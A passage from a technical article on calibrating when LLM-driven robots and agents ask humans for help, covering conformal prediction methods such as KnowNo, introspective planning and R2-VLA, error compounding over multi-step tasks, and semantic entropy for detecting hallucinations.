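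KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of tasks and asked for help in 67%. Simple Set matched that plan success rate but asked for help in 81% of tasks, and Ren and colleagues had to search for the setting that produced the match, a nominal failure rate of 24%. Without help, the model's first choice was correct in 62% of tasks.

If these figures all describe the same mix of tasks, they give a rough idea of what the questions achieved. KnowNo takes the model's first choice when it acts without asking, so in every 100 tasks the questions corrected about 25 plans that would otherwise have been wrong. The robot asked for help in 67 tasks. In the other 42 of those 67 tasks, the answer didn't change the outcome, because the first choice was already right or the set did not contain a right option. Some of those 42 questions may still have been worth asking, since a guess between two bowls, for example,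 is right half the time.

The robot completed only 76% of the tasks, well short of 85%. The guarantee still held, because it covers only the plan, and 87% of the plans were correct. The arm carried out its actions successfully about 86% of the time, and 0.87 × 0.86 is 0.75, close to the observed completion rate. Asking more questions would not make the arm more reliable, so to complete 85% of tasks, the planner would need to be right about 99% of the time, which would require a much lower ε and many more questions.

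Ren and colleagues also ran the planner, without the robot, on GPT-3.5. This model was biased towards the letters D and E over A and B, whatever they stood for. Because the program shuffles the options, this bias is unrelated to the right action and only adds noise to the scores. Plan success was still 87%, but the help rate rose to 86%. A version of PaLM-2L trained to follow instructions kept the help rate at 67% and cut the average number of options offered to the user from 2.22 to 1.86.

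Help rates depend at least as much on the requests as on the model. When Ren and colleagues gave a two-armed robot only ambiguous instructions, the help rate was 92%. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023) reports a help rate of 2.56% for a different planner using GPT-3.5 on multi-step missions, at a 95% target. So these help rates are mainly useful for comparing methods within the same study.

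### Reasoning before the letters

KnowNo's model picks a letter without first reasoning about which options fit the request. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) added this reasoning in *Introspective Planning*. They collected 400 tasks with the valid options marked and had the model explain why those options were valid. For each new request, the program adds the three most similar tasks and their explanations to the prompt. The model lists the possible steps, reasons about them in the same way, and then gives the letter probabilities used for conformal prediction.

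The test used GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks with more hazards than the original ones, such as a request to put "the tray" in the oven when one tray is metal and the other plastic. A task counted as a success if the set contained what the user wanted, so the success rate assumes that the user answers correctly when asked and that the robot's arm carries out the action. The conformal methods were set to a target success rate of 85%.

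| Method (GPT-4 Turbo) | Success | Help rate | Asked although the request was clear | Wrong when acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Prompt Set | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The reasoning step removed most of the needless questions. KnowNo asked for help on about half of the clear requests, while the robot with reasoning asked on about one in sixteen. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the drop was larger, from 88.5% to 9.0%. The robot asked less often because the correct options scored higher in calibration, which allowed a higher cutoff that fewer wrong options passed.

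KnowNo was within one percentage point of its 85% target, but more than a third of the actions it took without asking were wrong (last column).

The table's results for Prompt Set are less favorable to conformal prediction. In 2023 Prompt Set was the worst method on the tabletop tasks. With GPT-4 Turbo it nearly matched KnowNo's success with far fewer questions, and on the original kitchen tasks it both succeeded more often than KnowNo (90.0% against 83.0%) and asked for help less often (65.5% against 72.0%). A stronger model can apparently list good options even when its letter probabilities are a poor guide. But Prompt Set was not reliable. On a separate set of tasks that all involved a hazard, its success fell to 55%, while KnowNo maintained 83% by asking for help in 78% of them.

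In the "direct" version of introspective planning, the model writes the set itself after reasoning, with no conformal step, and it did best on almost everything. Liang and colleagues list its lack of a guarantee as a drawback. It does lack one in the sense that the user can't choose a failure rate, but a developer can test any fixed rule on labelled cases. A success rate of 96.5% on 200 tasks means 7 failures, which gives 99% confidence that the true success rate is at least about 92%, provided that nobody tuned the prompt on those tasks and that new tasks resemble them. Conformal prediction needs much the same conditions, but it also lets the user raise or lower the failure rate without redesigning the prompt.

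The reasoning raises the cost of running GPT-4 Turbo on the original kitchen tasks from $4.80 with KnowNo to $9.80 with direct introspective planning. Someone also has to mark the valid options in the extra tasks. About 100 extra tasks gave satisfactory results, and using more than 200 improved them little.

### Training the model for smaller sets

Another way to get better scores is to change the model. Ren and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on their own tasks (fine-tuning), but it memorised the examples instead of learning from them. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) had more success with Gemma3-1B, a small open model, and built the prediction set into its training.

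Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for giving the correct action a high probability. Wang and colleagues add a penalty for runners-up that would trigger a question. If *p* is the probability of the correct action, *r* that of its strongest rival and *c* the conformal cutoff, the extra penalty is

max(0, *r* − *c*) if *p* ≥ *c*, and 0 otherwise.

If the cutoff is 0.18, the correct action has a probability of 0.70 and a rival has 0.25, the penalty is the 0.07 by which the rival exceeds the cutoff, and training pushes the rival down towards the cutoff. If the correct action has a probability of only 0.10, it is not in the set, so the penalty is zero and only the ordinary objective raises that probability. The cutoff depends on the model, so the training program recalculates it at regular intervals. An older penalty, designed for image classifiers, penalizes large sets even when the correct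 action is missing. Gemma learned nothing from this penalty because it began training confidently wrong, and small changes to the model then barely changed the penalty.

The tests took place in a grid world where an agent with six possible actions finds, carries and places coloured objects over several steps. At a 95% target, the untrained model needed help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 12.7% of steps, and the added penalty cut it further to 9.7%. The penalty also raised the share of missions finished without a question from 41.2% to 49.8%. It reduced the help rate from 3.7% to 1.0% at an 85% target, but only from 14.4% to 13.3% at a 96% target. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning, and the conformal penalty helped most, proportionally, when the user tolerated more failures. At the 85% target, the agents finished about 97% of missions correctly, which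 suggests that their cutoffs were still more cautious than necessary.

### Including the arm and the camera

Introspective planning and CoFineLLM improve the scores, but their guarantees don't cover the arm. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, extend the guarantee to the arm by having the model choose between motions instead of written steps. The arm's control program proposes several motions. A learned simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, describes each outcome in words, for example that the robot inserts the block into the back right hole. The model then picks a letter from a list of these descriptions and a last option, "none of the above". If the arm can't do the task, none of the predicted outcomes will match the instruction, and the last option is the correct one.

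The robot can therefore make two kinds of request. If the prediction set contains several options, it asks the user what they meant. If the set contains only "none of the above", clarifying the instruction won't help, so the robot asks a person to correct its movements and trains on the corrections. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenarios over earlier methods that use the model's choice without calibration. The arm no longer has to succeed every time, but the simulator's predictions have to be accurate, because the model chooses before the real outcome occurs.

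Yuan and colleagues also calibrate on the lowest-scoring suitable option, whereas Ren and colleagues used the highest-scoring one. The set then has to contain every reading that fits the instruction, so in the example with the Sprite and the Coke, a lucky guess would not count as a success. This requirement probably makes the sets larger. Liang and colleagues tried a different method with a similar aim, having the model judge whole combinations of valid options, but they returned to the simpler version because the resulting sets were too conservative.

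*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) describes a robot that estimates its uncertainty about which visible object a phrase refers to, and uses this estimate to decide whether to ask. One comparison keeps the same cameras and grasping software but lets GPT-5.1 decide when to ask, which separates the benefit of the estimate from the benefit of good vision. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model's scores for navigation actions, so the scores depend directly on what the robot sees rather than on a text description of it.

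Conformal prediction can also put error margins on a robot's perception, without involving a human. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed nonconformity score with a small neural network that takes the surroundings into account. This made the margins around detected objects 46 to 54% narrower at about 90% coverage. In simulated navigation with faulty sensors, the robot kept farther from obstacles in tight places than in the open. It reached its goal in 91.5% of runs, compared with 87.8% with a fixed margin, and took shorter detours.

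A developer who calibrates perception, planning and movement separately has to divide the acceptable failure rate among them, because in the worst case their failures never coincide and the rates add up. If the user accepts a 15% failure rate, each part could be allowed 5%, but the planner would then have to ask for help more often to stay within its 5%. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen experiment, the arm alone accounted for 14 of the 15 percentage points.

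## Tasks with many steps

The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps in a task. In most of the examples so far the robot made a single decision, but clearing a table or booking a trip takes many, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If a task has ten independent steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes about 60% of tasks without a mistake (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To raise that to 95%, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

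### Why accuracy per step doesn't settle accuracy per task

Real steps are not independent, so even the 60% figure is only a rough guide. If each of the ten steps goes wrong 5% of the time, the share of tasks without a mistake could be anywhere from 50% (if no task contains more than one mistake) to 95% (if the mistakes all fall in the same tasks).

Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that confidence scores have the same problem. Suppose a task has two steps, and one toss of a fair coin decides both, with heads meaning success and tails meaning failure. An agent that gives each step 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated at both steps. Multiplying the two confidences gives the task a 25% chance of success, but the true chance is 50%. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the task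 never succeeds. No formula that uses only the step confidences can be right in both cases.

For two steps that succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Two steps at 95% give 90.25% when ρ is 0 and about 91.7% when ρ is 0.3.

Errors at different steps are usually positively correlated, because a mistake tends to leave the agent in a worse position for the next step. Mistakes therefore cluster in some tasks and more of the other tasks have none, so the true success rate is higher than the product of the per-step success rates.

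Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, played each of 134 games several times, with a limit of 50 steps per attempt. They counted a step as right if it did not lengthen the plan that the simulator's built-in planner would need to finish the game. By step 20, the product of the step success rates was 49%, but the measured chance of making no wrong step was 62%. By step 50, the figures were 14% and 27%.

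Part of this gap arises because some games are harder than others. When Lin and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same game, a step was still more likely to be right if no earlier step had been wrong. The correlation was 0.04 under the lenient rule above for counting a step as right, and 0.40 under a strict rule that required progress.

If an agent multiplies its confidence in each step and gets an estimate of task success that is far too high, the cause is probably overconfidence at each step. Positive correlation between steps cannot explain the error. In chains of four maths problems that a model answered in one shared context, compounded overconfidence shifted the estimate by about 47 percentage points, while dependence between steps shifted it by only about 5.

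The ALFWorld runs also show why a trigger has to work early. In runs with a wrong step, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through on average, and the model's stated confidence in that action averaged 86%. In 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of them succeeded.

Qwen's forecasts of whether it would finish the game were on average 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. A fixed cutoff on these forecasts would therefore trigger too many questions early in a run and too few late. Llama-3.1-8B did worse, with an AUROC of 0.29, meaning its forecasts were usually higher in runs that failed than in those that succeeded. Both models are small, and the results may not carry over to stronger ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, answering questions by looking up articles, also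 became more overconfident as a run went on, although few of its runs lasted long enough to measure this well.

Calibrating a conformal threshold on single steps does not prevent errors from compounding over a task. Even if the correct option is in the prediction set at 95% of steps, that does not determine how often it is in the set at every step of a task. The 95% rate may not hold either, because what a robot sees at each step depends on what it did before, so steps pooled from many runs are generally not exchangeable with the steps of a new run, as conformal prediction requires.

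One crude fix is to divide the target failure rate among the steps and calibrate each step separately. For ten steps and a 5% failure rate overall, each step gets 0.5%. But each step then needs at least 199 calibration cases before the robot can rule out any option, and the developer has to know the number of steps in advance. Dividing the rate this way also allows for the worst case, so the robot asks for help more often than it needs to.

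### Calibrating on the weakest step

The planner KnowNo avoids the division by treating a whole task as one calibration case. For each past task, Ren and colleagues record the probability the model assigned to the correct option at each step and use the lowest as the task's score. The rest of the conformal calculation stays the same.

Suppose a robot has to put away three items, and the model gives the correct options probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80. The task's score is the lowest of these, 0.35, which is 0.65 as a nonconformity score. With 19 such tasks and a target failure rate of 10%, the cutoff is the second lowest of the 19 scores. If the cutoff is 0.12, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.12, at every step of every new task. In at least 90% of new tasks, the lowest probability given to a correct option will reach the cutoff, so the robot will keep the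 correct option at every step.

The calculation ranks complete tasks, but the robot has to decide at step one without knowing what step two will be. It can do this because a task's score is the lowest of its steps' scores, which is above the cutoff exactly when every step's score is. Checking each step as it arrives therefore gives the same answer as checking the finished task.

An average could not be applied one step at a time in this way. Suppose the probabilities of the correct options had to average at least 0.5 over two steps. A correct option with a probability of 0.3 at the first step would pass if the next one had 0.8 and fail if it had 0.6, but the robot would have to decide whether to ask before it knew the second probability.

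Exchangeability now has to hold between tasks, and the steps within a task can depend on each other in any way. The calibration tasks record what the robot sees after a series of correct actions, whereas a robot in use can make a mistake and end up somewhere unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues show that this difference doesn't add to the failure rate. As long as the correct option is in the set, the robot takes the correct action, with or without help, so it stays on the kind of path that the calibration tasks followed. Once the correct option drops out, the task already counts as a failure, so later steps can't raise the rate.

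When several actions are acceptable, this argument requires the person to choose the one with the highest model probability. If a robot may pick up three blocks in any order, there are six correct sequences, but calibration follows only the one that takes the most probable acceptable block at each step. A person who picks a different acceptable block sends the robot down a path that the calibration did not cover. Ren and colleagues therefore list the options in order of the model's probability and ask the person to choose the first acceptable one. A user who prefers an acceptable block further down the list would have to be told not to choose it.

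Scoring each task by its weakest step makes the robot ask for help more often in long tasks. Suppose the correct option's score falls below 0.3 at 2% of steps, independently. With one-step tasks, a robot with a 10% target failure rate could use a cutoff above 0.3. With ten-step tasks, the score falls below 0.3 at least once in 18% of tasks, so the cutoff has to be lower, and the robot then considers more options even at easy steps. If the hard steps cluster in a few tasks, fewer tasks have a low score and the cutoff can be higher. Calibrating on whole tasks accounts for this clustering, but dividing the target failure rate by the number of steps does not.

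Ren and colleagues tested the method with a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's tastes. The person liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets, but the prompt revealed only some of these preferences. The target success rate was 75%, and each method ran for 50 trials on the real arm.

KnowNo's plans were right in 76% of trials, and the arm completed the task in 74%. Without help, the robot completed the task in 38%. With 50 trials, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the closeness to the 75% target is partly luck, but the gain over acting alone is far too large to be luck.

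The robot asked for help at 58% of steps, but it asked at least once in 92% of trials. If each item takes one step and the questions are spread evenly, the chance of three steps in a row without a question is 0.42³, or about 7%, close to the observed 8%. A person could have left the robot alone to sort the food in only 4 of the 50 trials. The help rate per step therefore makes a robot look more independent than it is, increasingly so as tasks get longer.

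Simple Set, which uses the model's probabilities without calibrating them, reached the same plan success at a nominal failure rate of 42%. At that setting, it asked a human at 72% of steps and at least once in every trial. With the nominal failure rate set to the 25% that the user wanted, it asked at 87% of steps.

### Routes of different lengths

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) applies the same idea to navigation, where an agent follows written directions through a building by moving between photographed viewpoints. Routes vary in length, and the number of possible moves changes at every viewpoint, but neither affects the calibration because each route contributes one number, the highest nonconformity score of any correct move along it.

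The second change in episode-normalised conformal prediction (ENCP) is to normalise the scores. Before taking the highest score, Feliren and colleagues divide each score by 2 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the model's most probable move at that viewpoint. This loosens the cutoff where the model is uncertain. If the calibrated threshold is 0.6 and the most probable move has a probability of 0.95, the set includes moves with a probability of at least 0.37. If the most probable move has a probability of 0.40, that minimum falls to 0.04. They also trained a small network to choose the divisor, but it produced larger sets without a consistent gain in coverage.

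The usual shortcut is to pool all the steps and calibrate on them as if they were separate cases. An experiment compared this with ENCP, calibrating both methods on buildings that the navigation models had seen in training and testing them in new ones. For a model called DUET and a 70% target, the pooled threshold covered the correct move at only 61% of steps. Its sets held one move on average, so the agent would almost never have asked for help. ENCP covered 90% of steps, but its sets averaged 5.2 moves.

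The change of buildings could lower coverage by itself, so this comparison does not show how much of the shortfall comes from pooling. ENCP also targets coverage of whole routes, which makes a test of individual steps much easier for it to pass. When Feliren and colleagues split one pool of routes at random, ENCP's whole-route coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average, but in the new buildings it fell short in five of six conditions.

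Feliren and colleagues then simulated help for DUET, with the simulator supplying the correct move whenever the set was too large. They varied how large a set had to be before the agent asked:

| When the agent asks | Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 moves in the set | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 moves | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 move | 68.7% | 98.8% |

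Most of the benefit came from the first third of the questions. An operator might well accept the limit of 8 moves, but the coverage guarantee would then no longer limit the agent's mistakes. When the set contains three moves, for example, the agent takes the one it ranks highest without asking, and the correct move may be one of the other two.

Feliren and colleagues add that help changes what the agent sees afterwards, so their coverage result is not guaranteed to hold on routes where the agent received help. KnowNo avoids this problem only because it calibrates on sequences of correct actions, which are the sequences that correct help produces.

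### Calibrating on complete runs

A developer can also skip the prediction set, let the agent attempt whole tasks with help available, and count how many fail. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, do this for robots whose model turns camera images and an instruction straight into arm movements, without a lettered list of options to choose from. Their system, R2-VLA, gives each proposed movement an uncertainty score and asks an expert when the score is above a threshold λ.

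The score comes from a small network that predicts how far the proposed movement is from the one an expert would make. The calibration method would also work with other scores, such as token probabilities or disagreement between whole runs, because the guarantee concerns only how often the task fails.

Liu and colleagues take the statistical test from *Learn then Test*, a framework by Angelopoulos, Bates and others. It works like this:

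1. Fix a list of *K* candidate thresholds in advance.
2. Run the agent on every calibration task once with each threshold, with the expert answering whenever it asks, and count the failures.
3. For each threshold, calculate how likely it would be to see that few failures if the true failure rate were exactly ε. The number of failures would then follow a binomial distribution.
4. Certify the threshold if this probability is at most δ/*K*, where δ is the accepted chance of certifying any bad threshold.
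5. Among the certified thresholds, use the one with the lowest help rate in the calibration runs.

Suppose a developer has 100 calibration tasks, 20 candidate thresholds and a target failure rate of 10%, and accepts a 5% chance of error in total. Each threshold must then pass a test at the 5%/20, or 0.25%, level. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing at most two failures in 100 runs would be 0.19%, and the chance of seeing at most three would be 0.78%. A threshold therefore passes only if it has at most two failures.

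The developer divides by 20 because each additional candidate threshold is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. This is called a Bonferroni correction. With a single candidate, four failures would be few enough to pass. If the developer tested 20 bad thresholds at the 5% level and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 64%. The correction also holds when the results are correlated, as they will be here because all the thresholds are tested on the same tasks.

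Allowing only two failures in 100 tasks is strict when the user would accept ten. A threshold with a true failure rate of 5%, half of what the user allows, would pass only 12% of the time, so the developer will often have to use a more cautious threshold that leads to more questions. With 400 calibration tasks instead of 100, a threshold can have up to 23 failures and still pass, and one with a true failure rate of 5% passes about 79% of the time.

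More data won't help if the expert fails more often than the developer will accept. An agent that asks at every step fails as often as the expert does, so if the expert fails in 12% of tasks and the developer wants a failure rate of at most 10%, probably no threshold will pass.

### Why every threshold needs its own runs

Asking a human changes what happens next in a task, which can change the later uncertainty scores. Scores recorded from a single run therefore can't reliably show how often each threshold would have led to a question, though using them would take much less work than running the agent again for each threshold. Raising the threshold can't increase the number of questions on a fixed list of scores, but it might when the agent is run again.

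Suppose a robot has ten decisions to make and asks an expert for help whenever its uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. At the third decision, it is about to grip a bowl badly, and its score is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it asks, the expert corrects the grip, and the remaining scores stay around 0.2, so it asks only once. With a threshold of 0.7, it goes ahead alone and knocks the bowl over. This puts it in a situation it has rarely seen, so its next seven scores are around 0.8 and it asks each time. Raising the threshold has raised the help rate from 10% to 70%.

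The help rate therefore need not fall steadily as the threshold rises, and Liu and colleagues run every candidate threshold separately. Testing 20 thresholds on 100 tasks takes 2,000 runs, each with an expert on hand, which is feasible in a simulator but seems impractical in a home kitchen. KnowNo's calibration needs only labels instead of these runs. Ren and colleagues report that labelling 400 multi-step examples took about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for single-step ones.

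In return, calibrating R2-VLA on complete runs includes failures that KnowNo's guarantee leaves out, such as an arm dropping things or an expert giving bad advice. This only works if the expert in the calibration runs is as good as the one who will answer later.

### Results with a simulated expert

Liu and colleagues tested R2-VLA with three models on LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark with four groups of ten tasks. A separately trained policy acted as the expert and supplied one decision each time the robot asked. Its training data included demonstrations of the evaluation tasks, so it was probably a better helper than a person new to those tasks. They used 200 calibration runs and ten candidate thresholds, and set the total chance of error at 5%.

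The robot met its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group. In the other, it reached 78.9% against a target of 80%, and Liu and colleagues suggest the shortfall may be due to the limited number of test runs. But the targets were modest, between 35% and 80%, and mostly about five to ten points above the robot's success rate on its own. Average success rose by 9 to 11 points, and the robot asked for help at 21% to 49% of its decisions, depending on the model.

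The results for the model that asked most, π0-FAST, show how much depends on asking at the right moments:

| How π0-FAST decides when to ask | Average success | Decisions on which it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| Distance to the nearest stored example | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| Spread of the model's own action probabilities | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| Learned uncertainty score | 72.0% | 49.0% |

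Having an expert take over a randomly chosen half of the decisions added less than three points, presumably because the robot soon undid the expert's progress. Using the learned score to choose which half to hand over added nine points, which is much better but still a small gain for that much help. On the long tasks, the robot asked for help at 66% of its decisions and succeeded in only 43% of runs.

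Liu and colleagues also varied the number of calibration runs. Increasing it from 50 to 400 cut the average help rate from 55% to 46% and left success at about 72%, as one would expect from a test that becomes less strict with more data.

The success rates are harder to reconcile with the test. With 50 runs, ten thresholds and an 80% target, a threshold passes only if at most two runs fail, a success rate of at least 96%. Yet on the three groups of tasks with an 80% target, the chosen thresholds produced success rates of 79% to 84% in the evaluation. A threshold with a true success rate of 84% would have less than a 1% chance of passing. Either the calibration runs were considerably easier than the evaluation runs, or the procedure was applied less strictly than described. The results are good evidence that the learned score helps choose better moments to ask, but weaker evidence that the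 certified failure rate is reliable.

R2-VLA also stores the expert's corrections and shows them to the model as examples in later tasks. Over several rounds, the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less. But new examples change how the robot behaves, so the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds. Liu and colleagues therefore recalibrate with fresh runs after every round. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, they have to divide it among the rounds. With five rounds, 20 thresholds and 100 runs per threshold, a developer with a target failure rate of 10% could certify a threshold only if the robot failed at most once in that threshold's 100 runs.

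## Measuring disagreement between samples

KnowNo and the planners that build on it choose from a short list of lettered options, but agents often have to produce things that don't come from a list, such as a date, a search query or a program. A trigger based on repeated samples can handle these as well. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample *K* answers to the same prompt, at a temperature above zero.
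2. Sort the answers into groups that mean the same thing.
3. Turn the sizes of the groups into one number for how much the answers disagree.
4. Ask a person if that number is above a cutoff.

### The majority share

Suppose that on Wednesday 7 October a user tells an office assistant to move a review meeting to "next Friday". The assistant's program samples ten answers. Six give the new date as 16 October, three as 9 October, and one as 17 October, which is a Saturday.

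Self-consistency is the degree to which repeated samples give the same answer. Its simplest measure is the share of samples in the largest group, which is 60% here. If the developer requires at least 70%, the assistant asks the user which date they meant, using the groups as the options.

Another version averages over pairs of answers. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) splits each of five answers into claims. For every pair of answers, it divides the number of claims they share by the number that appear in either. This suits longer answers, which can agree in part. When each answer is a single claim, the result is the share of pairs that agree. In the meeting example, 15 pairs agree on 16 October and 3 on 9 October, which is 18 of the 45 pairs, or 40%.

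The majority share does not depend on how the remaining samples divide. If six of ten samples agree, it is 60% whether the other four agree with each other or all differ.

### Entropy over meanings

Entropy measures the spread of the whole distribution. If group *i* holds a share *p*ᵢ of the samples, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. The unit is the nat because the formula uses the natural logarithm. With ten samples, the entropy is 0 when they all agree and ln 10 = 2.30 when they all differ.

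The entropy depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. The six answers that choose 16 October might include "Moved to 16 October" and "The review is now on Friday the 16th". If all ten answers are worded differently and a program counts each wording as a separate group, the entropy is 2.30 instead of 0.90. It would also be 2.30 if all ten answers chose 16 October in different words, so the assistant would ask about the date even though its samples agree on it.

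*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, the entropy of the answers after grouping them by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer don't count as disagreement. In the paper's example, a model gives the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the wordings but only 0.33 over the meanings.

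Semantic entropy and the majority share can rank requests differently by doubt. Ten samples split 7, 1, 1 and 1 have a larger majority than ten split 6 and 4, but their entropy is also higher, at 0.94 against 0.67. The three stray answers may be slips that a majority vote would correct, while four samples for a second date suggest a reading the user could well have meant. If so, the agent has more reason to ask about the 6–4 split, and the majority share ranks the two requests better than entropy does.

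### Testing whether two answers mean the same

Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "The service launched on 1 October 1998" and "the service launched in 1998" are not equivalent, because the first entails the second but not vice versa. The test also has to include the question, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and so cannot entail anything.

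DeBERTa, a small language model trained to recognise entailment, reads two answers in both orders to test whether each entails the other. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the test was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Ten answers make 45 pairs, but the program needs fewer comparisons because it checks each new answer against only one member of each existing group. This shortcut relies on the test being consistent. If the test matches answer A with B and B with C but not A with C, the groups depend on which answer the program looks at first.

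*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) later used GPT-3.5 to judge whether sampled answers meant the same thing, and GPT-3.5's judgements agreed well with those of human raters. The test can be too strict, however. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The program put the year and the full date in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

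The missing day makes no difference in a quiz, but an assistant booking a ticket needs it. For an agent, a better test is probably whether the answers would lead to the same action.

Long answers take more work to compare, because two paragraphs can agree on some claims and differ on others, or cover different subjects. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into individual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They then computed the entropy of the new answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

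### Probabilities or counts

The meeting example used the share of samples in each group as an estimate of the group's probability. Farquhar and colleagues call this count-based version discrete semantic entropy. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works even when a model's token probabilities are unavailable.

When token probabilities are available, a program can add up the probabilities of the different wordings in each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1. Suppose the three samples are "16 October" with probability 0.45, "Friday the 16th" with 0.05 and "9 October" with 0.10. The group totals are 0.50 and 0.10, which rescale to 0.83 and 0.17, and the entropy is 0.45. The count-based version gives 0.64 because it uses only the two-to-one split, and counting three samples cannot reveal that the third was an unlikely draw.

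Farquhar and colleagues use the average log-probability per token so that longer sentences are not penalised. This correction has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, compared results with and without it and found that neither was clearly better.

Farquhar and colleagues report that counting samples performs about as well as using the model's probabilities. In the tests by Ciosek and colleagues, counting was usually slightly worse with two samples and about as good with five. With two samples, the count-based entropy is either 0 if they agree or 0.69 if they don't, so it can only separate requests into two groups.

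### Temperature and the number of samples

Higher temperatures make the samples more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted errors best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details. They generated the answer being tested separately, at a temperature of 0.1, because the samples used to measure disagreement don't have to include the answer the user sees.

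Even if temperature has little effect on how well entropy ranks requests, it changes the entropy values. For example, if a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the entropy is 0.50. It falls to 0.22 at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 0.64 at a temperature of 2. A developer who changes the temperature therefore has to choose a new cutoff.

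A small number of samples can miss an answer. If the model gives an answer 10% of the time, that answer is absent from ten samples 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and from five samples 59% of the time. Seeing it at least once with 95% probability takes 29 samples. If the model reads "next Friday" one way 80% of the time and the other way 20%, five samples all agree in about a third of cases, and the assistant then acts without asking.

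Missing answers also make the count-based entropy too low on average. If the true probabilities in the meeting example were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true entropy would be 0.90, but estimates from ten samples would average 0.78 and estimates from two samples would average 0.37. This bias matters less if the developer chooses the cutoff using the same number of samples the agent will use. The random variation remains, and only more samples or better use of each sample can reduce it.

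### How well disagreement predicts errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy with OPT, a family of open models, on about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, each about a passage given to the model. With the 30-billion-parameter model and ten samples per question, the AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA.

Much of that performance came from counting the groups. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained 1.9 different meanings on average when the model's answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. The number of meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79. On CoQA, the averages were 1.3 and 1.8, and the number of meanings alone gave an AUROC of only 0.66, so the sizes of the groups mattered more.

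Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test with six newer open models on five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, questions from Google searches and arithmetic word problems. The models answered in a full sentence, without a supporting passage. Over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, AUROC averaged 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy over token sequences. A method that showed the model its own samples and asked whether its answer was true averaged 0.70.

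The study tries to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes names the right variant and sometimes a different one, depending only on the random draw. Comparing samples exposes such errors, but not errors the model repeats every time.

Benchmarks from 2026 are less favourable. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 ways of detecting errors on 17 datasets, with the same model outputs for every method. Methods that needed samples used the same five answers, drawn at a temperature of 1. These are the average AUROCs over the question-answering datasets for some of the methods:

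| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
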